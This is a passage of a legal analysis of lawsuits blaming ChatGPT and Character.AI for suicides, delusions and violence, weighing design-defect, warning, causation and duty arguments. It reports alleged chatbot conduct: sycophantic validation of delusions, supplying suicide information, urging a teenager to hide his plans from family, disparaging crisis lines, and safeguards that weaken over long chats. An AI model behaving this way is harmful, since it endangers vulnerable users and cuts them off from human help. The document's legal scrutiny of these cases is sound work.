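| Missing age checks or parental controls | Children can use the product without a parent's knowledge | *Garcia*, *Raine* |
| Shortened safety testing | A week of tests in place of months | *Raine*, *Irwin*, *Carrier*, *Lines* |

The plaintiffs object to anthropomorphic design, including phrases such as "I'm here for you," because a user may mistake them for real care. Carrier and Lines cite Altman's praise for *Her*, a film about a man who falls in love with an AI, as evidence that OpenAI wanted this effect. His praise is little evidence of whether the effect is dangerous. Many lonely people presumably like a warm reply and come to no harm, and a volunteer on a crisis line might use the same words.

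OpenAI's own statements are the best evidence of sycophancy. Irwin quotes the company as saying that it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this weakened the main signal "which had been holding sycophancy in check". OpenAI had thus trained the model partly to produce replies that people liked, and people like agreement. The company also admitted that GPT-4o had "skewed toward responses that were overly supportive but disingenuous".

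The timing of the faulty update is a problem for the plaintiffs, though. Carrier dates it to a few days after 17 April 2025, and OpenAI withdrew it about a week later. Adam Raine had died on 11 April, and Lines had attempted suicide in March. Irwin's worst period came in late May, after the withdrawal, when he sent 1,460 messages in 48 hours. The plaintiffs in all three cases therefore need to prove that the ordinary versions of GPT-4o were dangerously agreeable too. Irwin counts at least 1,298 replies that validated his delusions between May and August.

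Irwin also attaches an admission of fault that ChatGPT generated when his mother asked it to assess what it had done wrong. This is poor evidence because, if the model tends to tell people what they want to hear, as he alleges, it would probably have generated an admission of almost anything she suggested.

GPT-4o's memory feature, which OpenAI turned on by default, saved details about users and drew on them in later chats. In the most troubling example, Irwin returned to ChatGPT after about two months away, during which he had received psychiatric care, and it allegedly greeted him as "you glorious maniac" and resumed the delusion where they had left it. But memory also spares users from explaining a job or an illness again every day, and a safer chatbot might need more of it. The Raines complain that ChatGPT used stored information about Adam's despair to sound intimate but not to judge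 whether a new message was dangerous, which is an argument for using that information differently.

The age-check claim in *Raine* is unusual because ChatGPT's memory had allegedly recorded that Adam was 16, so OpenAI may not have needed an identity check to treat him as a child. OpenAI announced parental controls after the suit, but the Raines object that parents must find them and switch them on. They want OpenAI to block minors unless a parent gives verified consent, which would probably mean checking adults' ages too.

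The plaintiffs' testing claim is that Altman moved the launch of GPT-4o to 13 May 2024, a day before a Google event, and overruled staff who wanted more time. Carrier contrasts the resulting week of tests with the more than six months spent testing GPT-4, an earlier model. An employee reportedly said, "We basically failed at the process." Such evidence is damaging in a negligence case, but a hurried test alone does not make a design defective. More time also may not have helped. The team that called its testing "squeezed" evaluates catastrophic risks, which are very different from emotional dependence, and OpenAI updated the model several times before these users were harmed.

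### *Raine* under the two design tests

Adam Raine began using ChatGPT regularly in September 2024, for subjects such as geometry, chemistry and Spanish. By late autumn he was telling it about his loneliness, and in December he wrote that the thought of suicide calmed him. His parents allege that over the next few months it gave him information about suicide methods and discouraged him from letting his family discover his plans. They also allege that it offered to draft a farewell note five days before he died. OpenAI responds that ChatGPT directed him to seek help more than 100 times, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025).

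The Raines plead both of California's tests for design defect. Under the consumer-expectations test, they say an ordinary person would expect a chatbot not to become a child's confidant and then instruct and encourage him in suicide. They add that people expect safety features not to "degrade" in normal use. The second expectation is more vulnerable under *Soule* because it raises a technical question.

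An expectation of this kind has to fit the facts of each case. Carrier's complaint relies on an expectation that a chatbot will not encourage "delusional and conspiratorial convictions". The same wording appears in *Lines*, where it fits, but Alice Carrier's case is about suicide.

For the risk-benefit test, the Raines argue that a safer design was feasible because OpenAI already had the technology for it. Its moderation software estimates how likely each message is to contain self-harm content. The software allegedly flagged 377 of Adam's messages, 181 of them with more than 50% confidence and 23 with more than 90%, and the weekly number of flagged messages rose from two or three in December to more than 20 by April. ChatGPT also refuses some requests outright, such as a request for the full text of a copyrighted book. The Raines say OpenAI could therefore have made ChatGPT end the conversations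 as the flags accumulated.

This is probably the most persuasive part of their complaint, but the copyright comparison proves less than they claim. In their examples, ChatGPT declines a single request but does not end the chat. When it refused to draw a public figure for Adam, it invited him to ask for something else. So OpenAI could very likely have made the model refuse to discuss methods of suicide, but the copyright refusals do not show that the company had a feature ready for ending a conversation or alerting a parent.

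Detection is another difficulty. The Raines cite a claimed accuracy of up to 99.8% for self-harm content, but report that the software gave a self-harm score of 0% to the last photograph Adam uploaded, which showed his preparations. They argue that months of earlier messages made the photograph's meaning obvious. A system that judged the whole conversation might well have caught it, but the Raines describe only what such an analysis "would have revealed", so OpenAI can dispute how well it would have worked.

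Any automatic cut-off would also affect many other people. In October 2025 OpenAI said that about 0.15% of weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, which is about 1.2 million of its 800 million weekly users. If ChatGPT ended all of those conversations, some people would lose the only place where they had mentioned suicide, and others might learn to hide it. The Raines themselves cite an open letter in which clinicians recommended a middle course, where the chatbot would immediately say that it is not human and cannot give the support needed, and direct the person to someone they trust or to a crisis line.

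Altman has given OpenAI some evidence for the benefit side of the test. In October 2025 he wrote that mental-health restrictions had made ChatGPT "less useful/enjoyable to many users who had no mental health problems", and that the company would relax them in most cases. The Raines read this as proof that OpenAI puts engagement before safety, but a jury could also read it as evidence that their proposed design would make ChatGPT worse for many users. That loss would be considerable if the remedy were a colder chatbot. It would be close to nothing if ChatGPT only had to refuse information about suicide methods and keep referring the person to human help, so the Raines' case is strongest when they ask for this narrower change.

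### A model that behaves differently from one chat to the next

A design defect is supposed to be present in every copy of a product, but the same model can respond well to one suicidal user and terribly to another. Alice Carrier's mother concedes that GPT-4o responded appropriately in January 2025 when Alice said she wanted to hurt herself. By that summer, it was allegedly telling Alice that crisis lines could "feel downright dangerous".

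Test results are the plaintiffs' best way around this problem because a failure rate describes the model rather than a single chat. According to the Raines, OpenAI's August 2025 safety report on GPT-5 suggested that GPT-4o scored 100% on requests for self-harm instructions when each test was one prompt, but 73.5% in multi-turn conversations. Harder questions may explain some of the drop, but failing about a quarter of the multi-turn tests looks like a general weakness.

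On 26 August 2025, the day the Raines sued, OpenAI wrote that its safeguards were less reliable in long exchanges, where "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". For example, it said, a chatbot might first mention a suicide hotline but many messages later give an answer that breaks its safeguards. The Raines use this statement as an admission but also call it a distraction. They say ChatGPT often gave Adam no warning even in a first exchange, and they blame OpenAI's instructions rather than long exchanges.

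On 27 October 2025, OpenAI said it had made further changes to ChatGPT so that it would recognise distress better. Three days later, Lines asked to "speak with the I AM", and GPT-4o replied that it could not impersonate a divine being. He argues that OpenAI could have prevented his delusions all along. The exchange is good evidence that a safer response was feasible by October, but weaker evidence that it was feasible in March, when he was harmed, because OpenAI may have developed the technique in between.

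### Changes to OpenAI's rules

The introduction to the original complaint, *Raine v. OpenAI, Inc* (2025), did not mention changes to the rules OpenAI writes for its models. The amended version, from that autumn, gives them a central place:

- From July 2022, guidelines told ChatGPT to refuse requests for content that "promotes, encourages, or depicts" self-harm, with a reply such as "I can't answer that".
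- On 8 May 2024, five days before GPT-4o's launch, OpenAI replaced these with a document called the Model Spec. For mental health topics, the model was to help users feel heard, encourage them to seek support and offer crisis resources. It was not to "change or quit the conversation".
- On 12 February 2025, OpenAI left self-harm off its list of disallowed content and put it in a section on taking "extra care in risky situations". The model still "must not encourage or enable self-harm".

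The Raines allege that OpenAI made these changes to keep people talking, and that Adam's messages containing self-harm language increased tenfold after the February revision. But only that revision could explain a change in his use, because he began using ChatGPT regularly four months after OpenAI removed the refusal rule. The instruction not to quit was also already in place before that revision.

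The old rule also looks narrower than the Raines claim. They say it barred "any discussion" of suicide, but the text they quote covers requests for content that promotes or depicts self-harm. Carrier's complaint supports the narrower reading. In March 2024, while the old guidelines applied, her daughter asked ChatGPT how to deal with suicidal thoughts. It suggested a helpline, therapy and a safety plan rather than refusing to answer, and Carrier's lawyers call that reply appropriate.

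The rule changes still help the Raines prove negligence, because they show that OpenAI considered how to treat suicidal users and chose to have the model continue the conversation. The company can respond that the replies Adam allegedly received broke its rule against enabling self-harm, so the model failed to follow the design. The Raines' best answer is that a company that knows its rules fail in long conversations should design for that. They also allege that the rules conflicted, because the model had to refuse requests for help with suicide but also "assume best intentions" without asking users what they meant.

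### The missing warnings

In a design claim, plaintiffs argue that OpenAI should have built ChatGPT differently, while in a failure-to-warn claim they argue that it should have told people more about the product it did build. A jury that values ChatGPT's warmth and memory could still decide that the company should have disclosed the risks of those features.

The Raines say OpenAI should have warned that users can become dependent on ChatGPT, that harmful content can get past its safeguards, that those safeguards weaken in long conversations, and that minors face particular danger. They argue that these warnings might have made Adam more sceptical of the chatbot and allowed his parents to monitor his use or stop it. They add that a reasonable company would also have told regulators about the weakening safeguards and the changed rules.

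OpenAI's main defence is that ChatGPT made 100 or more referrals to crisis lines. The plaintiffs argue that if ChatGPT kept discussing suicide while making them, the referrals made it look safer than it was and were no substitute for a warning about the product itself.

To win, the plaintiffs must show that OpenAI knew or could have known of the risks in time to disclose them. They point to warnings from safety staff and outside experts, the moderation data, and Altman's remark that young people use ChatGPT "as a therapist, a life coach" and that "we haven't figured that out yet". Lines adds research that OpenAI published on 21 March 2025, a week before his suicide attempt and three weeks before Adam's death, which found that people who used ChatGPT for emotional expression tended to be lonelier. The research came too late for a warning at launch, but a company can add a notice to an app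 at any time. However, the research showed a correlation, and people may turn to the chatbot because they are already lonely.

Other evidence of what OpenAI knew came later. In August 2025, OpenAI said it had "learned over time" that safeguards weaken, but it didn't say when, so the plaintiffs will need internal documents to date the discovery. In October it estimated that 0.07% of weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. The Irwin complaint correctly puts this at about 560,000 people, while the Lines complaint puts it at 800,000. The Lines complaint also states that GPT-4o gave satisfactory answers in 27% of difficult mental-health conversations, but OpenAI's evaluators found that rate for later models. Even the correct figures show only how common the problem was in October, not what OpenAI knew in the spring.

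In the adult cases, it is less clear whom OpenAI should have warned. Carrier says a warning would have let her daughter make an informed decision, but she concedes that Alice already knew ChatGPT was non-sentient software. Alice would have learned nothing from a notice that ChatGPT is not a person, so the useful warning would have been about dependence or failing safeguards. Lines says a warning would also have prompted his family and friends to discourage or monitor his use. OpenAI could notify a 16-year-old's parents through a linked account, but it has no comparable way to reach the relatives of a 34-year-old, who may not want them to know what he discusses with a chatbot.

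## Whether the design caused the harm, and who must answer for it

A plaintiff who proves that a chatbot was defectively designed must also prove that the defect caused the injury. The defect must have been a substantial factor in causing the harm, and no later event can have broken the chain of causation. When someone has died by suicide, the defendant will argue that the person's own decision was such an event.

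California's Supreme Court approved the substantial-factor test for negligence in *Mitchell v. Gonzales* (1991). The court objected to the older phrase "proximate cause" partly because jurors might take it to mean the cause nearest in time. That helps the chatbot plaintiffs, since the nearest cause of a suicide is always the act of the person who died. A defect can also be a substantial factor alongside others, such as depression or a breakup.

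But the defect must normally have changed the outcome. In *Bromme v. Pavitt* (1992), a California appeals court held that relatives cannot recover damages for a late cancer diagnosis if the patient would probably have died anyway. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* cites both cases and predicts that the negligence and wrongful-death claims will depend on causation. Under this rule, Adam's parents in *Raine* must show that he would probably have lived if ChatGPT had been designed differently.

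### Why a suicide can break the chain

Courts traditionally treated suicide as a deliberate act for which nobody else was liable. They made an exception for hospitals and jails, which can watch and restrain the people in their custody. In *Tate v. Canonica* (1960), a California appeals court added other exceptions. A defendant who carelessly causes a mental illness may be liable if the illness produces a suicidal impulse the person cannot control, but not if the person can still understand and control his actions. A defendant who meant to cause serious distress may be liable even without such an impulse.

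The uncontrollable-impulse exception suits some plaintiffs better than others. Joe Ceccanti's widow describes a psychiatric break that could plausibly have left him unable to control his actions. Adam Raine and Joshua Enneking allegedly discussed their plans with ChatGPT, and OpenAI can argue that planning shows control. Their families would probably need psychiatrists to testify that a severely depressed person can plan carefully and still be unable to stop.

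The Raines' lawyers have described their amended complaint as alleging intentional misconduct, perhaps to invoke *Tate*'s more generous rule. That argument would be weak, because a company can choose to keep suicidal users talking without meaning to distress them.

More broadly, the plaintiffs argue that a suicide should not excuse the company if suicide was the danger that made the design unsafe. The Raines call Adam's death "the predictable result of deliberate design choices", according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). OpenAI's software was scoring messages for signs of self-harm, so the company can hardly say that it did not foresee the risk of suicide. Zane Shamblin's parents make a similar argument about their son, alleging that OpenAI accumulated extensive data on his suicidal thoughts while ChatGPT continued to validate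 them, according to McGuireWoods.

The four suits that rely on California's ban on aiding suicide can argue that such a law would achieve little if the suicide itself excused whoever helped. But the ban covers only deliberate help, and it is unclear whose intention would count when a model wrote the words.

Foreseeability may not be enough in California. In *Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988), parents sued a church whose pastors had counselled their suicidal son. The state's Supreme Court held that the pastors, who were not therapists, had no duty to refer him to a professional. OpenAI can argue that a chatbot owes no more than a pastor does. The Raines can answer that ChatGPT made Adam's situation more dangerous, which is worse than failing to send him to a doctor. *Nally* is a bigger problem for Amaurie Lacey's father and Enneking's mother, who allege that OpenAI should have alerted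 someone.

### Duty and warnings in *Garcia*

Character Technologies argued that Megan Garcia had "not alleged a cognizable legal duty", according to George Mason University. Florida and California generally require custody or something similar before holding one person responsible for another's suicide. Garcia conceded that the company never had physical custody of her son but argued that its control over an app aimed at children was enough. Judge Conway of the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida noted that she cited no authority for this.

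Conway found a duty on a different basis. Under Florida law, anyone whose activity creates a "generalized and foreseeable risk of harming others" must take precautions if they can control the risk. At this early stage, it was enough that Garcia had alleged that the defendants knew about the dangers of Character.AI and released it to the public anyway.

Conway's reasoning is thin. She did not explain why the general rule should create a duty when the specific rule about suicide did not, or decide whether Sewell's own act broke the causal chain. The defendants asked for permission to appeal before the case ended, but she refused in July 2025, according to the case history in McWaters and Stubblefield's *AI-Based Technologies and Products Liability Law* (2026).

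In *What the Megan Garcia case tells us about AI Liability*, Sayidali interprets the ruling to mean that developers must anticipate a type of harm, such as self-harm among children who use a companion app, but not the exact events that lead to a particular death. Sayidali also notes that Florida's threshold for foreseeability is low, so a claim based on the same facts could fail in another state.

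Judge Conway was more specific about causation in the failure-to-warn claim. In Florida, a plaintiff loses that claim if she did not read the product's warning or already knew about the risk. The defendants wanted Garcia to allege that she had monitored Sewell's use of technology, used parental restrictions or routinely read warnings. Conway knew of no authority requiring a plaintiff to plead a history of heeding warnings. She accepted Garcia's allegation that she would have kept her son off the app if she had known of its dangers as sufficient.

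Garcia would still have had to prove at trial that Sewell's parents would have acted on a clear warning about Character.AI, but she had good evidence. They had taken him to a therapist, who did not know about the app and blamed social media, and they had confiscated his phone five days before he died. Parents who went this far would probably have acted on a warning.

No California court appears to have ruled on duty or causation in a chatbot case. Mondaq's *How generative AI cos. can navigate product liability claims* noted that the court in *Raine* had not decided either question. The coordinated cases have not reached trial since then.

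### OpenAI's answer in *Raine*

In its answer, filed on 25 November 2025, OpenAI called Adam's death a tragedy but said a full reading of his chats showed that it "was not caused by ChatGPT" (Claims Journal, 2025).

One of OpenAI's arguments is that ChatGPT referred the user to crisis resources and trusted people at least 100 times. AEI's *Suicides, settlements and unresolved chatbot issues* quotes OpenAI as adding that the model repeatedly refused to respond to many of his queries about self-harm. Google has offered a similar defence of its chatbot, Gemini, after a user's suicide. Its *Our statement on the Gavalas lawsuit* says that Gemini "clarified that it was AI" and that Google's models are "not perfect".

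The Raines answer that the referrals were a small part of what Adam read. They count 1,275 mentions of suicide by ChatGPT, about six times as many as by Adam. The count is crude because a message urging someone to call a suicide hotline also mentions suicide. Still, the referrals do not explain the replies that allegedly helped him plan. OpenAI could argue that if 100 referrals did not save Adam, another would not have either. That would be a reasonable answer to a demand for more referrals, but the Raines say ChatGPT should have withheld information and ended the conversations.

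OpenAI next points to Adam's life before and outside ChatGPT. He told the chatbot that he had had recurring suicidal thoughts for several years before he used it, and that he had repeatedly reached out to people he trusted but they had ignored him.

The plaintiffs can reply that a defendant must take its victims as it finds them. A careless driver who hits someone with brittle bones is liable for the broken bones, and a company with hundreds of millions of users should expect some of them to be suicidal. In response to the allegation that people ignored Adam, the Raines blame ChatGPT for isolating him from his family. But Adam's history is OpenAI's best argument on causation, because it makes it harder to show that he would have lived without the defect.

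The company also says that Adam broke its usage policies, which "prohibit the use of ChatGPT for 'suicide' or 'self-harm'", as quoted in PC Gamer's *OpenAI says teen's misuse of ChatGPT is to blame for his suicide*. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, called the filing "disturbing" and said OpenAI was blaming Adam for using ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act".

The law mostly supports Edelson. Product makers have to design for the ways people actually use their products, including some misuses, which is why car makers must plan for crashes. California's standard jury instruction treats misuse as a complete defence only if it was so extraordinary that the maker could not reasonably have foreseen it. OpenAI wrote a rule against using ChatGPT for self-harm and built software to detect it, presumably because it expected people to do it. Adam's age further weakens the terms, since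 minors can usually cancel contracts, as Garcia did on her son's behalf.

Misuse could still reduce the damages, because California lets jurors assign the injured person a share of the fault even in a strict-liability case, as its Supreme Court held in *Daly v. General Motors* (1978). But asking a jury to assign fault to a dead 16-year-old would be risky for OpenAI.

### What the evidence can show

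Chatbot plaintiffs often have a dated record of what the model wrote and how the user replied, whereas people who sued over films and games could rarely prove what the product had communicated at each moment. OpenAI's *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) says that the Raines quoted "selective portions" of Adam's chats and that the company gave the court the transcripts under seal. In December, the company added that the family had chosen to keep only some of them sealed. The transcripts may help both sides, because OpenAI's evidence of Adam's earlier suicidal thoughts comes from what he told ChatGPT.

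A transcript shows what the user read, but it is weaker evidence of why he acted. The most useful passages are probably those in which the chatbot talked the user out of something he was about to do that might have saved him. For the Raines' case on causation, ChatGPT's alleged advice that their son hide his plans from his family is more important than its general warmth, because his parents could have stepped in had they known. A claim that ChatGPT supplied information is weaker if the user could easily have found it elsewhere.

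The number of suicides among chatbot users is weak evidence that chatbots cause suicide. About nine in every 100,000 people worldwide die by suicide each year. At that rate, about 72,000 of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users would die by suicide each year even if the chatbot had no effect. The real figure could be quite different because users are not a random sample of humanity, but many people who die by suicide will have used ChatGPT recently. To show that the product raises the risk, researchers would have to compare similar people who did and did not use it, or who used different versions.

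Families who sued over antidepressants had evidence from placebo-controlled trials. In 2004 the US Food and Drug Administration pooled 24 trials in children and adolescents and found suicidal thinking or behaviour in about 4% of those taking the drugs, against 2% of those taking a placebo. No comparable trial exists for chatbots, and the existing studies address narrower questions. It would be unethical to assign suicidal teenagers to a sycophantic model to test whether it harms them.

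**Loneliness and dependence.** The research that OpenAI published in March 2025 included a four-week experiment with the MIT Media Lab on 981 adults. The researchers randomly assigned people to text or voice versions of ChatGPT and to different kinds of conversation. People who used it more each day were lonelier and more dependent on it, but this too was only a correlation, because they chose how much to use it. The experiment had no group that went without a chatbot and did not measure suicidality.

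**Delusions.** Olsen, Reinecke-Tellefsen and Østergaard searched the records of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients in Denmark for mentions of chatbots. They found 38 patients whose chatbot use had potentially harmful consequences, most often worsening delusions. Clinicians do not routinely ask about chatbots, so the search probably missed cases. The study also had no comparison group, and some of these patients might have deteriorated without chatbots. Still, it makes it more plausible that a chatbot can aggravate an existing illness, which is close to what Michael Lines, who has bipolar disorder, alleges.

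In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Cheng and colleagues randomly assigned people to flattering or less flattering AI replies about personal conflicts. The flattered group became more convinced that they were right and less willing to make amends. This is the most relevant evidence for a design claim because the researchers varied the alleged defect itself. But becoming more certain that you were right in an argument is very different from developing psychosis.

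On the day the Raines sued, Fortune reported on a RAND Corporation study of how ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude answer questions about suicide. The researchers asked each chatbot 30 questions, 100 times each, and had 13 clinicians rate how risky the questions were. None of the chatbots directly answered the riskiest questions, but they were inconsistent on questions of intermediate risk. These results help show that the safeguards needed work, but they aren't evidence about causation because no suicidal person took part.

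The plaintiffs' experts will have to rely heavily on each person's transcripts and medical history. OpenAI will probably ask judges to exclude testimony that a chatbot can cause suicide at all. If they agree, OpenAI could defeat many of the coordinated cases at once.

### The social media verdicts

In *K.G.M. v. Meta*, the Los Angeles case of March 2026, Meta blamed the plaintiff's difficult home life for her harm. The jury still found that negligence in designing and operating the platforms was a substantial factor, as McWaters and Stubblefield note. The same dispute has continued ahead of later trials. In September, the two sides argued over whether jurors should hear about alleged domestic violence in the plaintiffs' homes, according to Law360's *Social Media Cos., Teens Spar Over Evidence Ahead Of Trials*. OpenAI's evidence about Adam's life will raise similar questions.

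K.G.M.'s case is an imperfect analogy for the chatbot cases. She survived, so no suicide had broken the chain of causation, and she could tell the jury what the apps had done to her. She had used social media for years, starting as a young child, and researchers have studied its effects for much longer than they have studied chatbots. But she could not point to a message in which Instagram itself had encouraged her to hurt herself. The chatbot families allege a more direct cause of harm, though one that is also closer to speech.

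A New Mexico jury found against Meta in the same week and imposed $375 million in penalties. That verdict is a poorer guide because the state sued under its consumer protection law and did not have to prove what had injured any particular child.

### Google, the founders and Sam Altman

Garcia sued Google as well as Character Technologies, although Google neither made nor distributed the app. She argued that Google had supplied a component, much as a tyre company supplies a car maker. A component maker is liable if its component was defective and caused the harm. It is also liable if it substantially participated in integrating a sound component into the product and the integration made the product defective.

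Garcia alleged that Google contributed intellectual property and AI technology to the app's development and supplied the computing power it needed. She identified the model's human-like manner as the defect. Judge Conway let the claim proceed, though she said it would not be enough alone that Character Technologies used technology Google had made public.

Conway also allowed a claim that Google had aided and abetted the harm, which requires actual knowledge of the wrongdoing and substantial help. Google's employees had researched the dangers of LaMDA, the model on which Character.AI was allegedly based. Conway contrasted Google's help with Twitter's service to Islamic State, which the Supreme Court had found insufficient in *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023). Twitter was open to everyone, whereas Google had allegedly tailored its services to one company. The ruling should therefore pose little risk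 to an ordinary cloud provider, but it might put a close partner at risk. The estate of Suzanne Adams has sued Microsoft along with OpenAI, alleging that Microsoft approved GPT-4o's release despite knowing that OpenAI had cut short the safety testing.

The claims against Character.AI's founders depended on whether a Florida court had jurisdiction over them. Garcia conceded that it had none on the usual grounds, but argued that the company was the "alter ego" of Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas. She had to show that they dominated the company and misused its corporate form in a way that caused the injury. She alleged that they had founded it to get round Google's safety rules and left a "shell of a company" behind when they returned to Google. Conway gave her time to gather evidence and let the founders renew their objection after 90 days. The case settled before the court decided whether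 they were personally liable.

Sam Altman lives in California, so the plaintiffs suing him there do not have this difficulty. Under California law, company officers are liable for wrongs they personally direct or take part in, but not merely because of their position. The Raines therefore emphasise Altman's alleged decision to bring forward GPT-4o's launch. Edelson told Fortune that the case would test whether OpenAI and Altman "rushed a dangerous version of ChatGPT to market".

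Causation is harder to prove in the claim against Altman. Even if he did overrule his staff, the Raines must show that more testing would have revealed the danger and that OpenAI would have fixed it before Adam started using ChatGPT four months later. Strict liability is also hard to apply to him because it usually covers businesses that make or sell a product, not their executives.

California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars a company that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in its defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The law still allows evidence about causation, foreseeability and other people's fault, so it does not affect any of OpenAI's main arguments in *Raine*. It also may not apply to deaths in 2025.

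### When the victim never used the chatbot

Lawyers for Suzanne Adams's estate wrote that she "never used ChatGPT" and could not protect herself from a danger she could not see (quoted in Collins, O'Brien and Ortutay, 2025, *Openai microsoft wrongful death lawsuit*). Product law can cover people like her, since Florida and California both extend strict liability to bystanders, such as a pedestrian hit by a car with bad brakes.

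In these cases, nobody can argue that the victim chose to die or broke the terms of use. But the killer's crime may break the causal chain, and the company is liable only if it could have foreseen violence against others. When Judge Seeborg let *Lyons* continue, he explained that a failure-to-warn claim depends on the specific risks the defendant knew about, which may differ between self-harm and harm to others (Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted*). The plaintiffs' evidence that OpenAI knew about suicidal users may therefore help Adams's estate only a little.

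OpenAI made a similar argument in September 2026, in one of the suits over the Florida State University shooting. It said it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the attack, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

That argument is harder to make about the school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026. OpenAI's systems had flagged the attacker's account for "gun violence activity and planning", according to Michigan Public's report on the first seven suits. The plaintiffs in those suits say OpenAI was negligent in not telling the police, and that ChatGPT was defective. Another 30 people who were at the school sued OpenAI and Altman in September, accusing executives of putting the company's image ahead of public safety (Bond, 2026, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs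 put image ahead of safety*).

In April 2026 a San Francisco judge ordered OpenAI to keep an alleged stalker's account suspended and give his chat logs to the woman suing the company, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*. The emergency order did not settle whether OpenAI owed her a duty.

The nearest precedent for such a duty is *Tarasoff v. Regents* (1976), in which California's Supreme Court held that a therapist whose patient threatens someone must take reasonable steps to protect that person. A therapist knows the patient and has professional training, while OpenAI has software that flags messages from strangers, sometimes wrongly. Courts will also have to consider that a duty based on those flags may encourage companies to detect fewer threats, if only a company that detects a threat can be liable for ignoring it.
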